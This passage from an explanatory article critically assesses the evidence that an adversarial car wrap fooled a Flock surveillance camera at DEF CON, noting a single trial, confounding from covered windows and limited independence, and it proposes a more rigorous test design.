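A single pass cannot prove that, because one success in one trial is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 2.5% to 100%. The test also used a wrapped vehicle, while all 11 models in hamradio.my's list detect people, detect faces or recognise faces. Some use general designs that can also learn to find cars, but the reported success rates are for people in patterned clothes and are weak evidence about a wrapped vehicle.

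Donut Media's film, which came out around the beginning of September, shows less favourable results. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) reports that the camera was over 90% confident that the unwrapped Yaris was a vehicle. It still detected the car with the pattern on the bodywork, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only when the team covered the windows as well. Carscoops does not make clear whether this last run was the one at DEF CON.

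According to Swearingen, the camera saves a picture only if it detects a car with at least 75% confidence. If so, the pattern only had to lower the confidence by a little over 15 points, which is much easier than making the car disappear almost completely from the detector's output, as many laboratory tests require. However, if a single frame above the threshold triggers the camera, the confidence has to stay low for the whole pass. Hiding a road sign from a moving car is difficult for the same reason.

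The film also doesn't show how much the pattern contributed. Windows help make a car recognizable, so covering them with plain vinyl might have lowered the confidence too. Carscoops mentions no test with a plain wrap, although the project uses a plain black control in its digital trials. The pattern failed in the film's most direct comparison, which is between the bare car and the car with patterned bodywork.

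The final result was also not a strict transfer attack. The team could read the camera's confidence, and when they saw that the first version did not work, they covered more of the car. In effect they queried the camera and changed the attack in response, even if they never used its scores to optimise the pattern. The first attempt, which covered only the bodywork, is therefore the better test of transfer from the open-source models, provided that nobody tuned the pattern on a Flock camera beforehand.

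Donut Media made the film together with noRecognition, so it is not an independent check. Neither Carscoops article quotes Flock on the result. A more informative trial would fix the design in advance and drive the car past several cameras many times. Some passes would use the optimised pattern, and others a plain wrap or a scrambled version of the same colours, always covering the same parts of the car. Someone outside the project could count how often each camera saved a picture and withhold the counts from the team until the end.
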